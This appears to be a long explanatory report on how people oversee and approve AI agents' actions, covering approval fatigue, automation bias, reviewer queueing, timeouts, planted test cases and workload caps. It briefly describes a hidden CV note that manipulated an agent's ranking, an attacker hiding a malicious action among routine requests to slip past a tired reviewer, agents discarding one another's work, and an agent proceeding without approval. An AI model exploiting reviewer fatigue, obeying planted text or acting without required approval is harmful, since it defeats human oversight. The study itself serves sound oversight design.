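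People also tend to accept an automated system's suggestion even when they could see that it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people tasks such as choosing the best job applicant, with help from an agent that an attacker had manipulated. For example, one applicant's CV contained a hidden note that changed the agent's ranking. Of the participants who saw only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed anything odd about the agent's work. The share was 20% with a constant reminder on the screen and 25% with an alert that interrupted them when the output looked suspicious. The paper gives conflicting sizes for these three groups, so the order of the results is more reliable than the exact percentages. Technical experts did no better than the other participants. About three quarters of all participants were confident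 beforehand that they could spot problems with AI.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes made planted mistakes. They readily noticed mistakes that caused a visible failure, but often missed the others while feeling highly confident. One user whom the researchers had interviewed earlier reported not looking at much of what an agent does "unless it is not working". The participants were judging the agent's results, not approving its actions, but a reviewer who checks only when something looks wrong will also have trouble with live approval, because they have to decide before the action runs, when nothing has visibly failed yet.

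### The hospital that changed its warnings

Approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as requests accumulate, resembles what hospitals call alert fatigue. Alert fatigue seems to have occurred at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston after it replaced its own record system with a commercial one in 2015. Warnings about drug interactions rose from about 2 to about 11 per 100 outpatient medication orders. Clinicians' acceptance of the most severe warnings fell from 100% to 8.4%.

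Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018), who reported these figures in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, think fatigue explains only part of the fall. Acceptance had been 100% because the old system did not let clinicians prescribe the most dangerous combinations. Medium-severity warnings give a fairer comparison because clinicians could override them in both systems. Acceptance of those fell from 29.3% to 7.5%. Some of that fall could have come from a longer list of less important warnings, but acceptance also dropped for identical pairs of drugs, such as the antidepressant citalopram with the stomach drug omeprazole (from 29.6% to 8.9%).

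In March 2016 the hospital stopped showing the least severe warnings automatically, which halved the number of interaction warnings. Acceptance of the most severe warnings then rose, but only from 9.1% to 12.7%. It should have risen much more if the number of warnings had been the main problem. Fatigue therefore played a part, but a smaller one than the headline figures suggest.

Wright and colleagues think the design of the warnings mattered more. The old system showed a warning as soon as the clinician chose a drug, and clinicians had to answer each warning separately and give a reason for overriding it. The new system showed all the warnings together when the clinician came to sign the order, after most of the work was done, and clinicians could dismiss them all with one click and no explanation. It also made severe and minor warnings look much alike. When the hospital first separated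 its warnings by severity, years earlier, acceptance of medium-severity warnings rose from 10% to 29%.

Developers of agents face the same choices. They can show a request to delete a database in the same box as a request to list files, or they can make it look different and require a separate answer. They can also forbid actions that nobody should ever approve, as the old hospital system did, so that stopping them doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

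Yan's experiment also gives a reason to doubt that fewer prompts will make people more careful. A second group of participants saw only 10 requests each, because a language model had already approved eight harmless actions. They approved 46% of the requests that went beyond the task, compared with 40% in the group that saw all 18. A third group wrote their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw about 11 requests each and approved 67% of those that went beyond the task. This last comparison is imperfect, because participants who had forbidden a type of action never saw requests for it, so more of the answers came from permissive people. But even counting the actions their rules blocked automatically, the third group stopped only 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, fewer than the group that saw all 18 requests.

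### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem grows with use and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practices and the less she knows about the current situation, so she is least prepared on the rare occasions when she has to step in. An engineer whose agent carried out the last ten migrations hasn't done one herself recently, and may be a worse judge of the eleventh.

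They also describe a feedback loop that could make agents harder to oversee. Developers commonly train models on people's reactions to their output. A tired approver is more likely to accept a confident summary that is easy to skim. If a developer treats that approval as a sign of success, the agent learns to write more such summaries, which encourage the next approver to skim too.

Research on other uses of AI, such as essay writing, gives some support to the first part of the argument, as do accounts from developers who describe losing touch with the code they review. But Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and they cite no study of whether people get worse at approving agents' actions over months. Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session, which fits fatigue or habit better than a lasting loss of skill. The feedback loop is a plausible prediction, and the paper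 presents it as a possibility.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend better interfaces, training and planted test cases, but they question the argument that these measures are enough to restore people's attention. They are most sceptical of better explanations. Reading an explanation takes attention that is already short, and a fluent but mistaken one can make a person trust the agent more. A better interface also can't help much if an approver's employer rewards her for getting through as much work as possible.

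### How much do the remedies help?

The best evidence for better interfaces comes from Hossain and colleagues, who divided their 80 volunteers equally among four versions of the approval request.

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests blocked | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
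| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The fourth version added no facts to the third, but in the auditor example it stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and linked to the steps that showed this. That seems to have helped, but the experiment was too small to be sure. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for bad requests was somewhere between 20 percentage points lower and 4 points higher with the fourth version than with the third.

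In the weekend migration, this approach would replace `DROP DATABASE customers_old` with something like "This deletes the only complete copy of the customer records". Such a statement is useful only if the software can get it right, and in the experiment the researchers made sure it was right. Reviewers took twice as long as with the short description and still approved about a quarter of the bad requests. It is unknown whether they would keep reading the longer version after 50 harmless requests.

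A clearer interface can make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) describes a redesigned record of an agent's work that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. The 12 participants found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate overall. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than they had been with the old design. In earlier tests by the same team, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task reasonably.

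Designers can also slow people down on purpose. Mitchell and colleagues suggest, among other measures, asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, and asking them at important moments, "what assumption does this approval rest on?" The interrupting alert that Li and colleagues tested, a related measure, roughly tripled the share of people who noticed a problem, but three quarters still noticed nothing. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users like such systems less, so customers may switch these measures off.

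There is less evidence that training helps. After Li and colleagues showed participants how the agent had deceived them, most said they would be more careful in future, but the researchers did not test them again to see whether they were.

Planted test cases have a better record, at least for measuring attention. Evans and colleagues suggested using them for routine quality checks, and none of the radiologists in their study reported recognising a planted case during normal work. A company could plant test approval requests in the same way, replacing only the text of a prompt so that approving it does nothing. In an article, the AI company TinyFish advises making planted items indistinguishable from real work, running them continuously and tracking each reviewer separately, because a team's average can hide one person's decline.

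Measuring an individual reviewer's catch rate takes many tests. If a reviewer catches 4 of 20 planted commands, her true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 44%. At one planted command a week, those 20 tests would take nearly five months.

It is less clear that planted cases make people more attentive. In the mammogram study, the planted cases raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, which Evans and colleagues considered too small a change to affect how the radiologists worked. In laboratory experiments, showing people a burst of frequent targets before they search for rare ones can change how many they miss. A company could try this by starting each session with several planted commands, but none of these studies tested it on people who approve an agent's actions. Mitchell and colleagues propose using missed test cases to decide when someone needs a break, a different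 task or more training. They also warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge staff performance.

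## Can a person be available for as long as an agent works?

In May 2026, AI agents translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. They translated about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, or about 48,600 lines a day, and Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, was the only engineer supervising them. Sumner (2026) writes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that about 64 copies of Claude worked at once at the peak.

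The agents saved their work in 6,502 commits, which are recorded sets of changes to a program. About a quarter came between midnight and 8 a.m. Pacific time, including 306 between 2 and 3 a.m. on May 6. If Sumner had worked eight hours on each of the 11 days and approved every commit, he would have had 49 seconds for each. In the busiest hour, a commit arrived about every five seconds.

Sumner instead read the agents' output, looked for problems, and had Claude change the instructions when he found one. At least two other agents checked each agent's work for mistakes, and Bun's existing tests made over a million checks. About two minutes into the main translation, agents began running commands that set aside or discarded one another's unsaved changes. Sumner told Claude to forbid those commands in the instructions, which set a limit in advance rather than requiring the agents to ask for approval.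 He made the final decision to adopt the new code himself, after every test had passed. The new version introduced 19 known faults, and the team has fixed them all.

Few jobs suit this kind of supervision as well as this one did. Bun already had thorough tests, and its users kept the old version while the agents worked on a separate copy, so a bad commit did no lasting harm. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a model that the company had not yet released. The weekend migration has no such protection once the agent deletes the old database or emails the customers.

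### How long agents run

Most runs are short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is cut off by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand stretches of work lasted more than 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. That 45-minute figure then fell slightly, perhaps because many new users had joined.

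The rise was smooth across Anthropic's model releases. The company takes this as a sign that users were gradually trusting the agent with more ambitious work, and that models could already do more alone than people let them.

These figures cover only interactive sessions, so they leave out much of the longest work. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a computer that starts Claude Code five times a day with nobody at the keyboard. The agents fix bugs and add features to eight software projects, then leave proposed changes for the developer to review.

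*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a human expert takes, so the horizon measures difficulty rather than how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent five times as fast as an expert would finish a 40-hour task in eight hours.

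Time horizons have grown quickly, though the estimates are rough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the METR researcher Cotra (2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The plausible range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's tests were eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

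In METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned on November 20 that measurement was becoming harder. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

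Naam (2026) objects, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that real work is messier than METR's tests. He compared estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Those based on METR's method were 33 times as long as the figure OpenAI reported for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR-based estimates from other benchmark scores, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But even if he is right about what agents can finish, an agent can work all weekend on a task it eventually fails and delete a database along the way.

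### How many agents one person supervises

People also run many agents at once. Kathy Kam, head of engineering for Kiro, a coding product from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says a single engineer on the team may have as many as 50 agents running (Doerrfeld, 2026, *One engineer, 50 agents*). She says engineers should design the work so that each agent can "run with as little interruption as possible".

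In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) quotes a developer who runs up to 10 agents on most days, jumping between conversations and ending the day with a "fried" brain. Groth dealt with this problem by putting one agent in charge of each project to start and coordinate the others. For a time, a coloured mark on each conversation showed him whether its agent had work ready, needed an answer or was stuck. In two weeks, his agents made more commits to one of his apps than he had made in five years, and he describes himself as the bottleneck.

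These are accounts from enthusiasts and a company that sells such a product, so they show what some people do, not what is typical.

### Less approval, more interruption

Anthropic's study is the best evidence of how ordinary users supervise agents. The researchers could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, which people use mostly for programming. They also sampled 998,481 individual tool calls from the thousands of customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models. These calls covered a wider range of work, but the researchers could not reliably link them into sessions. To protect customers' privacy, they had Claude classify the calls and did not read them.

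In Claude Code, newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving actions in advance to stopping the agent when needed, or from gates to switches in Baum and Laux's terms.

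Anthropic sees the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still watching. They probably are, at least some of the time, although they may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. But the published reasons for interrupting have little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Nobody knows how many of these users would have stopped a deletion in time.

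For the customers' own agents, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. Both percentages are upper bounds on the involvement visible to Claude, which classified the calls, because the researchers found that it was nearly always right when it labelled a call as having no human involvement but sometimes labelled calls as having involvement when they had none.

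Claude judged only 0.8% of the sampled actions to be irreversible, or about 8,000 of the million. This suggests that most actions don't need a person's approval on grounds of irreversibility, but the estimate has several weaknesses:

- Claude judged each call separately, so it could miss a series of reversible steps with an irreversible result.
- It could not always tell a real payment from a simulated one, or see reviews that took place in a customer's own systems.
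- Agents that make many small calls, as coding agents do, count for more in the sample than agents that make a few important ones.
- The data comes from one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, before the longest runs described here.

### A queue for one person's attention

Approval requests for even a small share of actions can overwhelm a reviewer who supervises many agents. Suppose each agent sends three requests an hour. An agent that asked only about the irreversible 0.8% of its actions would reach that rate at 375 tool calls an hour, or about one every ten seconds. Suppose also the reviewer can handle 40 requests an hour, at 90 seconds each.

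Let λ be the number of requests that arrive each hour and μ the number she can handle. If requests arrive at random moments and some take much longer to judge than others, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from request to answer, in hours:

1/(μ − λ)

With 10 agents, λ is 30 and the average wait is 1/(40 − 30) of an hour, or 6 minutes. With 12 agents it is 15 minutes, and with 13 it is 60. The thirteenth agent adds three requests an hour, which cuts the reviewer's spare capacity from four requests an hour to one, so the wait quadruples. With 14 agents, 42 requests arrive every hour and she can answer 40, so the backlog keeps growing.

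This formula describes agents that keep working and sending requests while earlier requests wait. Under live approval, an agent sends no new requests while it waits, so the backlog appears as idle agents. The last two columns of this table use the mathematics for live approval, which also applies to a group of machines that share one mechanic.

| Agents | Average time to an answer if agents keep sending requests | Average time to an answer if each agent stops and waits | Agents idle at any moment, if they stop and wait |
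|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 1.4 |
| 12 | 15 minutes | 4 minutes | 2.0 |
| 13 | 60 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 2.4 |
| 14 | Grows without limit | 5 minutes | 2.8 |
| 50 | Grows without limit | 55 minutes | 36.7 |

With 14 agents, an answer takes five minutes, but a fifth of the agents are idle, which a manager who looked only at waiting times might miss. However many agents the company starts, no more than 13.3 can be working on average, because that many produce 40 requests an hour, the most one engineer can answer. If she ran 50 agents, about 37 would be waiting for her.

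She could clear the queue faster by reading less. If she spent 45 seconds on each request instead of 90, she could handle 80 an hour, and 14 agents that kept sending requests would get an answer in about a minute and a half. The agents would get back to work sooner, but she would give each request less attention, and her attention already declines as requests accumulate.

The calculation also assumes that approving requests is her whole job. If she could spend only 15 minutes of every hour on it, she would handle about 10 requests an hour. Three agents that kept sending requests would then wait about an hour for each answer.

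### Nights and weekends

Agents can work through the night, and a reviewer eventually goes home. If she works one eight-hour shift a day, a request made at a random time has a two-thirds chance of arriving while she is away. It then waits eight hours on average for her next shift. Over all requests, including those that arrive while she is at work, the average wait for a shift to begin is

2/3 × 8 hours ≈ 5.3 hours

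If she also takes weekends off, the average delay rises to over 15 hours. The weekend gap lasts 64 hours, from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday, and 38% of all requests arrive during it. The engineer's 55-hour delay in the weekend migration is therefore long but not extraordinary.

These averages don't include the queue that builds up while she is away. If ten agents kept sending requests for 16 hours, she would return to 480 of them, and clearing them would take her 12 hours before she could look at anything new. If the agents instead stopped whenever they needed an answer, each would work for about 20 minutes after she left. The last of the ten would stop after about an hour on average, and all of them would then sit idle until morning.

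Most users are away for longer than this. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reported that Claude Code use averaged 20 hours a week, which leaves 148 hours when the user is doing something else.

A company can pay people to cover the hours when one person is unavailable. Keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. But someone has to tell the night reviewer what the work is for. A colleague on duty at 2 a.m. who didn't plan the migration is less able than the engineer to tell whether `customers_old` is safe to delete.

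### What an agent can do when nobody answers

When no one is available to answer an agent's question, the simplest rule is for the agent to stop and wait, as a gate requires, but this is frustrating when the question was trivial. One Claude Code user described leaving the agent to work for hours on a large project and returning to find that it had asked a question early on and done nothing since.

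AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance for companies that build agents on its cloud, treats an agent that stalls indefinitely as a design mistake. It recommends a timeout, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. It also recommends monitoring the number of waiting requests so that the company notices a backlog. The guidance does not define a safe default, which is the hard part. The safe default for the deletion is to keep the database, but a developer could reasonably argue for either making or withholding a payment due on Sunday.

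An agent can also take silence as permission to proceed. In July 2026, users objected when Claude Code began proceeding without answers to its questions. Thariq, the Anthropic engineer who made the change, explained on the forum Hacker News that questions had been unexpectedly blocking long jobs. Thariq apologised for leaving the change out of the product's list of updates and said it should have been optional from the start, as it was by then.

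The dispute arose partly because some users had come to rely on the question tool as a safety gate, which Thariq had not originally meant it to be. The same kind of box may contain a question that can usually go unanswered without harm, such as what colour a button should be, or one that can't, such as which database to delete. When Claude Code stopped itself in Anthropic's autonomy study, it did so 35% of the time to offer a choice between approaches and 11% of the time to get approval or confirmation before acting. A timeout that applied to every question would remove some real approval checks along with the trivial questions.

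A commenter in the same discussion said that OpenAI's Codex continues after 60 seconds and that users can't turn this off, although some had modified the software themselves. Such a timeout is in effect a very short veto window, and it gives little protection even when someone is at her desk. The reviewer in the queue calculation needs 90 seconds for an average request, so about half of her reviews would take longer than 60 seconds even if she started each one immediately. With one shift a day, two-thirds of requests would go ahead with nobody there.

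An agent can avoid some of these problems by doing other work while it waits. The weekend agent, for example, can compare the two databases and draft the email to customers before it gets an answer about the deletion. Holloran's agents go further by turning everything they do into proposed changes, which he can accept or reject when he has time. The next run starts from whatever he has accepted. This works well in programming because developers already keep proposed changes separate from the program that people use.

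Continuing to work while waiting for an answer works less well when the later steps depend on that answer. If the agent spends Saturday building on a database layout that the engineer rejects on Monday, it has wasted a day's work and she has more to review. Agents that keep working while they wait also keep sending requests, which is why the second column of the table grows without limit.

The agent can often do the same job in a reversible way. It can rename the old database and block access to it, which requires only two more days of storage and lets the engineer check that nothing still depends on it. It can save the email as a draft. Kam's team at AWS sorts decisions in a similar way, using Amazon's terms: "two-way doors" are easy to undo and "one-way doors" are hard to undo. The team moves fast on optional add-ons and more carefully on features such as how Kiro stores memories, which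 become hard to undo once people rely on them.

A person can help by telling the agent when they are about to leave. Another Claude Code user in the July discussion tells the agent when they will be at dinner for two hours and what to work on in the meantime, and finds that this usually goes well. An agent that knows the engineer is leaving at 5 p.m. on Friday can ask its questions at 4. Asking before she leaves may be the only good option for the supplier's payment. If the payment is due on Sunday and the bank won't let anyone recall it, the agent has no reversible way to pay on time, so the engineer has to decide before she goes home.

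## How should a limited number of human approvals be used?

A reviewer who can read five requests a day carefully may end up approving them all by habit when there are five hundred. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) argues that asking for approval more often can therefore make a system less safe. Every request about a harmless action uses some of the attention that a later request about a dangerous one will need.

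### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

Turan tested this idea in a simulation with 125 actions by coding agents, labelling 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Turan chose hard cases on purpose. Some looked alarming but were harmless, such as deleting a folder of packages that can be downloaded again. Others hid a destructive command inside encoded text.

A language model gave most of the unclear actions a risk score from 0 to 100, and fixed rules scored the obvious ones. A program called a guard allowed every action that scored below a threshold and escalated the rest to a person. The penalty was 50 for allowing an action that should have been blocked, 5 for allowing one that needed approval, and 1 for escalating a safe action. If the reviewer never tires, these penalties make it better to escalate any action with more than a 2% chance of being catastrophic, because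 0.02 × 50 = 1. The guard was also poor at telling dangerous actions from safe ones in hard cases, and could avoid missing the dangerous ones only by escalating nearly all the safe ones too, so the lowest total penalty came from escalating almost everything.

Turan then made the reviewer's reliability *r*, the chance of stopping a dangerous action, depend on the load, which is the number of requests so far:

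*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − *C*))

*C* is the number of requests that the reviewer can handle before tiring. If *C* is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes up to the 25th request and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request. Reliability falls to 60% at the 45th request and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

| Requests before the reviewer tires (*C*) | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if the guard escalates everything |
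|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With *C* at 25, about 35 of the 83 dangerous actions pass at the best setting, and about 47 pass if the reviewer sees every action. These totals are high partly because two thirds of the actions are dangerous, a far larger share than in ordinary work. Even a perfect guard that escalated exactly those 83 would tire the reviewer, and 37% of them would still pass.

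The formula also gives a rule for when a request is worth making. Suppose an agent makes one extra request early in a long session, while the reviewer is fresh. Every later request moves one place back, so the reviewer is two percentage points less reliable for each of the 40 requests that fall in the declining stretch. If a share *q* of those are dangerous, the extra request loses 0.02 × 40 × *q* = 0.8*q* catches on average. It gains *p* catches, where *p* is the chance that the action it asks about is dangerous. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

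*p* > 0.8*q*

An action that is almost as likely to be dangerous as the later ones deserves a request, and one that is much safer doesn't.

### How far to trust the simulation

Turan says that the result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. The result depends heavily on how steeply attention falls. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of mammogram reading in which radiologists' rate of correctly calling patients back fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. If that fall was steady, the same reasoning gives *p* > 0.15*q*, so an early request would be worthwhile even for an action about a sixth as likely to be dangerous as the later ones.

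The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, unlike real reviewers. Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, which is worse than Turan's reviewer does when most exhausted. If a fresh reviewer caught 17% and tired in the same proportion as Turan's, the best share to escalate would stay the same, but 90% of dangerous actions would pass at that share, compared with 93% if the guard escalated everything. Choosing the right number of requests would therefore help much less than the table suggests.

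Some evidence also suggests that people don't read requests more carefully when they get fewer of them. Yan's participants did not, and the Boston hospital gained little from halving its warnings about drug interactions. Cutting harmless requests saves time, but it may not improve the answers to the remaining ones.

An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. Turan simulated this with *C* at 25. A guard that escalated 88% of routine actions sent the reviewer 44 of the first 50, so the malicious action was the 45th request and had a 40% chance of getting through. With a guard that escalated only 26%, the reviewer did not start to tire until the attacker had added about 100 routine actions. This comparison assumes that the second guard still escalates the malicious action, which a higher escalation threshold makes less likely.

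### Disagreement about which actions are risky

Escalating only risky actions would save human attention, but people may disagree about which actions are risky. Turan had three simulated reviewers label the same 125 actions. The reviewers were language models instructed to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The majority label matched Turan's own for 74% of the actions.

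The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. A rule to escalate risky actions would therefore produce 80 requests under the cautious reviewer's judgments and 38 under the pragmatic one's. For Turan's reviewer, who tires, reliability falls from 0.74 at the 38th request to 0.2 at the 80th, so the disagreement affects both the number of requests and how well the reviewer judges them.

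Some of the disagreement arose because the instructions called for different attitudes, and people who work together might agree more. Still, Waghmare and Sufi had difficulty labelling tools by reversibility, which suggests that the problem is real.

A company can reduce the confusion by writing rules about facts that a program can check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the examples of an agent that writes outside an allowed folder, attempts a forbidden operation or leaves out a required approval. "Ask before any payment over $500" is a similar rule. People may disagree about the amount, but they settle it once, and then the same requests reach the reviewer no matter who is on duty.

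### Research on when to hand a decision to a person

Researchers have studied a similar problem in systems that classify cases, such as applications for bank accounts. In *learning to defer*, a program learns which cases to decide itself and which to hand to a person. Handing over the cases where the program's confidence is lowest can waste the person's time, because a person may do little better on them. Suppose the engineer can answer one more request. The program judges a certain deletion correctly 60% of the time, and she would do so 65% of the time. For a certain payment, the figures are 80% and 98%. The program's confidence is lower for the deletion, but she adds 18 percentage points on the payment and only 5 on the deletion. If mistakes on the two would be equally harmful, she should get the payment.

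*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) adds workload limits to this approach. Without them, a system that always chose the best judge could send every case to the best analyst. The paper's system, DeCCaF, estimates how likely the program and each analyst are to be right about each case, then assigns a whole batch at once to keep the expected cost of mistakes low while respecting each analyst's limit. A manager can change the limits from day to day, such as when an analyst is off, without retraining the system.

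DeCCaF was tested on artificial bank account applications, with nine simulated fraud analysts. In the main setting, a missed fraud cost about 17.5 times as much as a wrongly rejected customer. Across all settings, DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average.

DeCCaF's simulated analysts are as accurate at the end of the day as at the start. FALCON, a system built by Zhang and colleagues, instead tracks how many cases a person has handled and learns when to stop sending more. In tests on image classification, this helped most when fatigue was severe. When the simulated people tired quickly, FALCON's accuracy, averaged over different amounts of human help, was 72.4, compared with 67.4 for the best competing method. When they stayed accurate, the scores were 79.6 and 78.8.

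These systems are hard to apply to agents' actions because they need many past decisions with known right answers. A bank usually finds out eventually which accounts were fraudulent, but a company that refuses a deletion may never learn whether it would have done any harm. Neither study tested its system with people working in real time, so it is unknown how much attention these methods would save in practice.

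Agents that share a reviewer also compete for that person's attention. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled agents that lack information and can search for it, ask the person or do other work. They proved that ranking each agent's question separately does not always give the best order, because the best choice depends on what else is waiting. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 artificial cases, it cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules.

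In the model, an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking early, because the person may answer while it works. The agent should also keep searching for the answer and withdraw the question if it finds it. But the model assumes that the person always answers correctly, so it accounts for delay and effort but not for careless approvals.

### Choosing which requests to send

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent ask for human approval when its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a preset limit. Any one of these conditions is enough, so each condition a company adds can only increase the number of requests. The rule does not depend on how many requests the reviewer has already answered.

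Sorting actions by type removes many approval requests at little risk. In the working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose 12 classes of action, ordered mainly by how hard they are to reverse. Drafting a document for a person is fully reversible, notifying a customer is hard to reverse, and releasing a wire transfer is irreversible. They point out that, judged by actions alone, an unsupervised agent that only reads data is less risky than one that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click.

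A small error rate can produce a large number of approval requests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that a program that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions will produce 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless actions. A reviewer who spent 90 seconds on each alarm would need 250 hours to answer them.

To decide which requests deserve the time, a company can estimate what each review is worth:

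value of a review = *p* × *H* × *d*

Here *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *H* is the harm if it goes ahead, and *d* is the chance that the reviewer would notice. Suppose a $400 payment has a 5% chance of being wrong and a database deletion has a 0.5% chance of destroying records worth $200,000. The expected harm is $20 for the payment and $1,000 for the deletion, so the deletion seems to deserve human review far more, even though it is less likely to be wrong.

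But the answer also depends on *d*. If the engineer would notice a wrong deletion half the time, her review is worth $500. If the request shows only `DROP DATABASE customers_old` and she would notice one time in 50, her review is worth $20, the same as reviewing a $400 payment if she always caught the wrong ones. The company would gain most by making the deletion request easier to judge, or by using a different check for it.

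### Approving plans and groups of actions

Approving one plan can replace dozens of separate requests, and the reviewer does it before getting tired. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read them. A company can save more of its reviewers' attention by sending them only the plans that need it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which software sends a person a summary when a plan exceeds a risk threshold, and the agent waits for an answer.

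A plan gives better protection if software checks the agent's later commands against it. Suppose the engineer approves a plan that lets the agent delete `customers_old` once, after a script has confirmed that the new database holds the same records. The software can then allow that command without asking her again, and stop the agent if it names any other database. A plan only to "retire the old database" would be too vague for the software to check commands against.

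People can also approve both the plan and each step. In the user study for *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), participants first worked with a written plan, then saw each action the agent proposed and could let it proceed, give feedback or specify a different action. This lets the user check each action but loses most of the time saved by approving only once.

Grouping requests is a compromise between approving a plan and approving every action. A reviewer who sees related requests together can notice dangers that are easy to miss when they arrive separately, such as that deleting both the database and an old backup will leave no copy. Each irreversible action in the group should still need its own answer, as the hospital's one-click dismissals suggest.

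Agents may group their questions when their messages are limited. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), agents that could send a simulated user only one message obtained 1.7 pieces of information per session, compared with 2.1 without a limit. They lost little information, although a message with several questions takes longer to read.

Once an agent had used up its allowance of questions, the software suppressed any more and told the agent to proceed with the information it had. That is reasonable for a question about a preference, but not for one about a deletion. A company that limits questions should not count required approvals towards the limit.

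### Capping the reviewer's load

A company can instead limit how much work each reviewer gets. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends a maximum load for each reviewer, level of risk and period of time. When requests exceed it, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers, none of which lets an action skip approval because the reviewer is busy.

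Such a cap can be expensive. Suppose a company limits each reviewer to 25 requests a day, the point at which the reviewer in Turan's main example starts to tire. An agent that makes three requests an hour would reach that limit in a little over eight hours, so each reviewer could cover only one agent for a working day, and a company with 50 agents would need 50 reviewers. The company would first have to reduce the number of requests, for example by letting agents do more in reversible ways.

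Nobody knows the right cap on how many agent actions a person should be asked to approve, and it probably varies with the person and the work. Reid and colleagues suggest tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often they catch planted errors. The rate of caught errors is the most useful for setting a cap, because it shows directly whether reviewers are still catching mistakes after their 20th or 40th request. Reid and colleagues also recommend leaving some decisions to people even where automation could handle them, so that reviewers keep their skills, but these decisions count toward the same cap.

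Hsu and colleagues would count habitual approval against a company. In their scheme, a system qualifies as one in which a person approves every important action only if the records show that reviewers take time over requests, sometimes change or reject them, and catch planted mistakes. If reviewers approve everything by reflex, the system belongs in a category with more autonomy, even if its settings require approval.

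### Setting limits in advance

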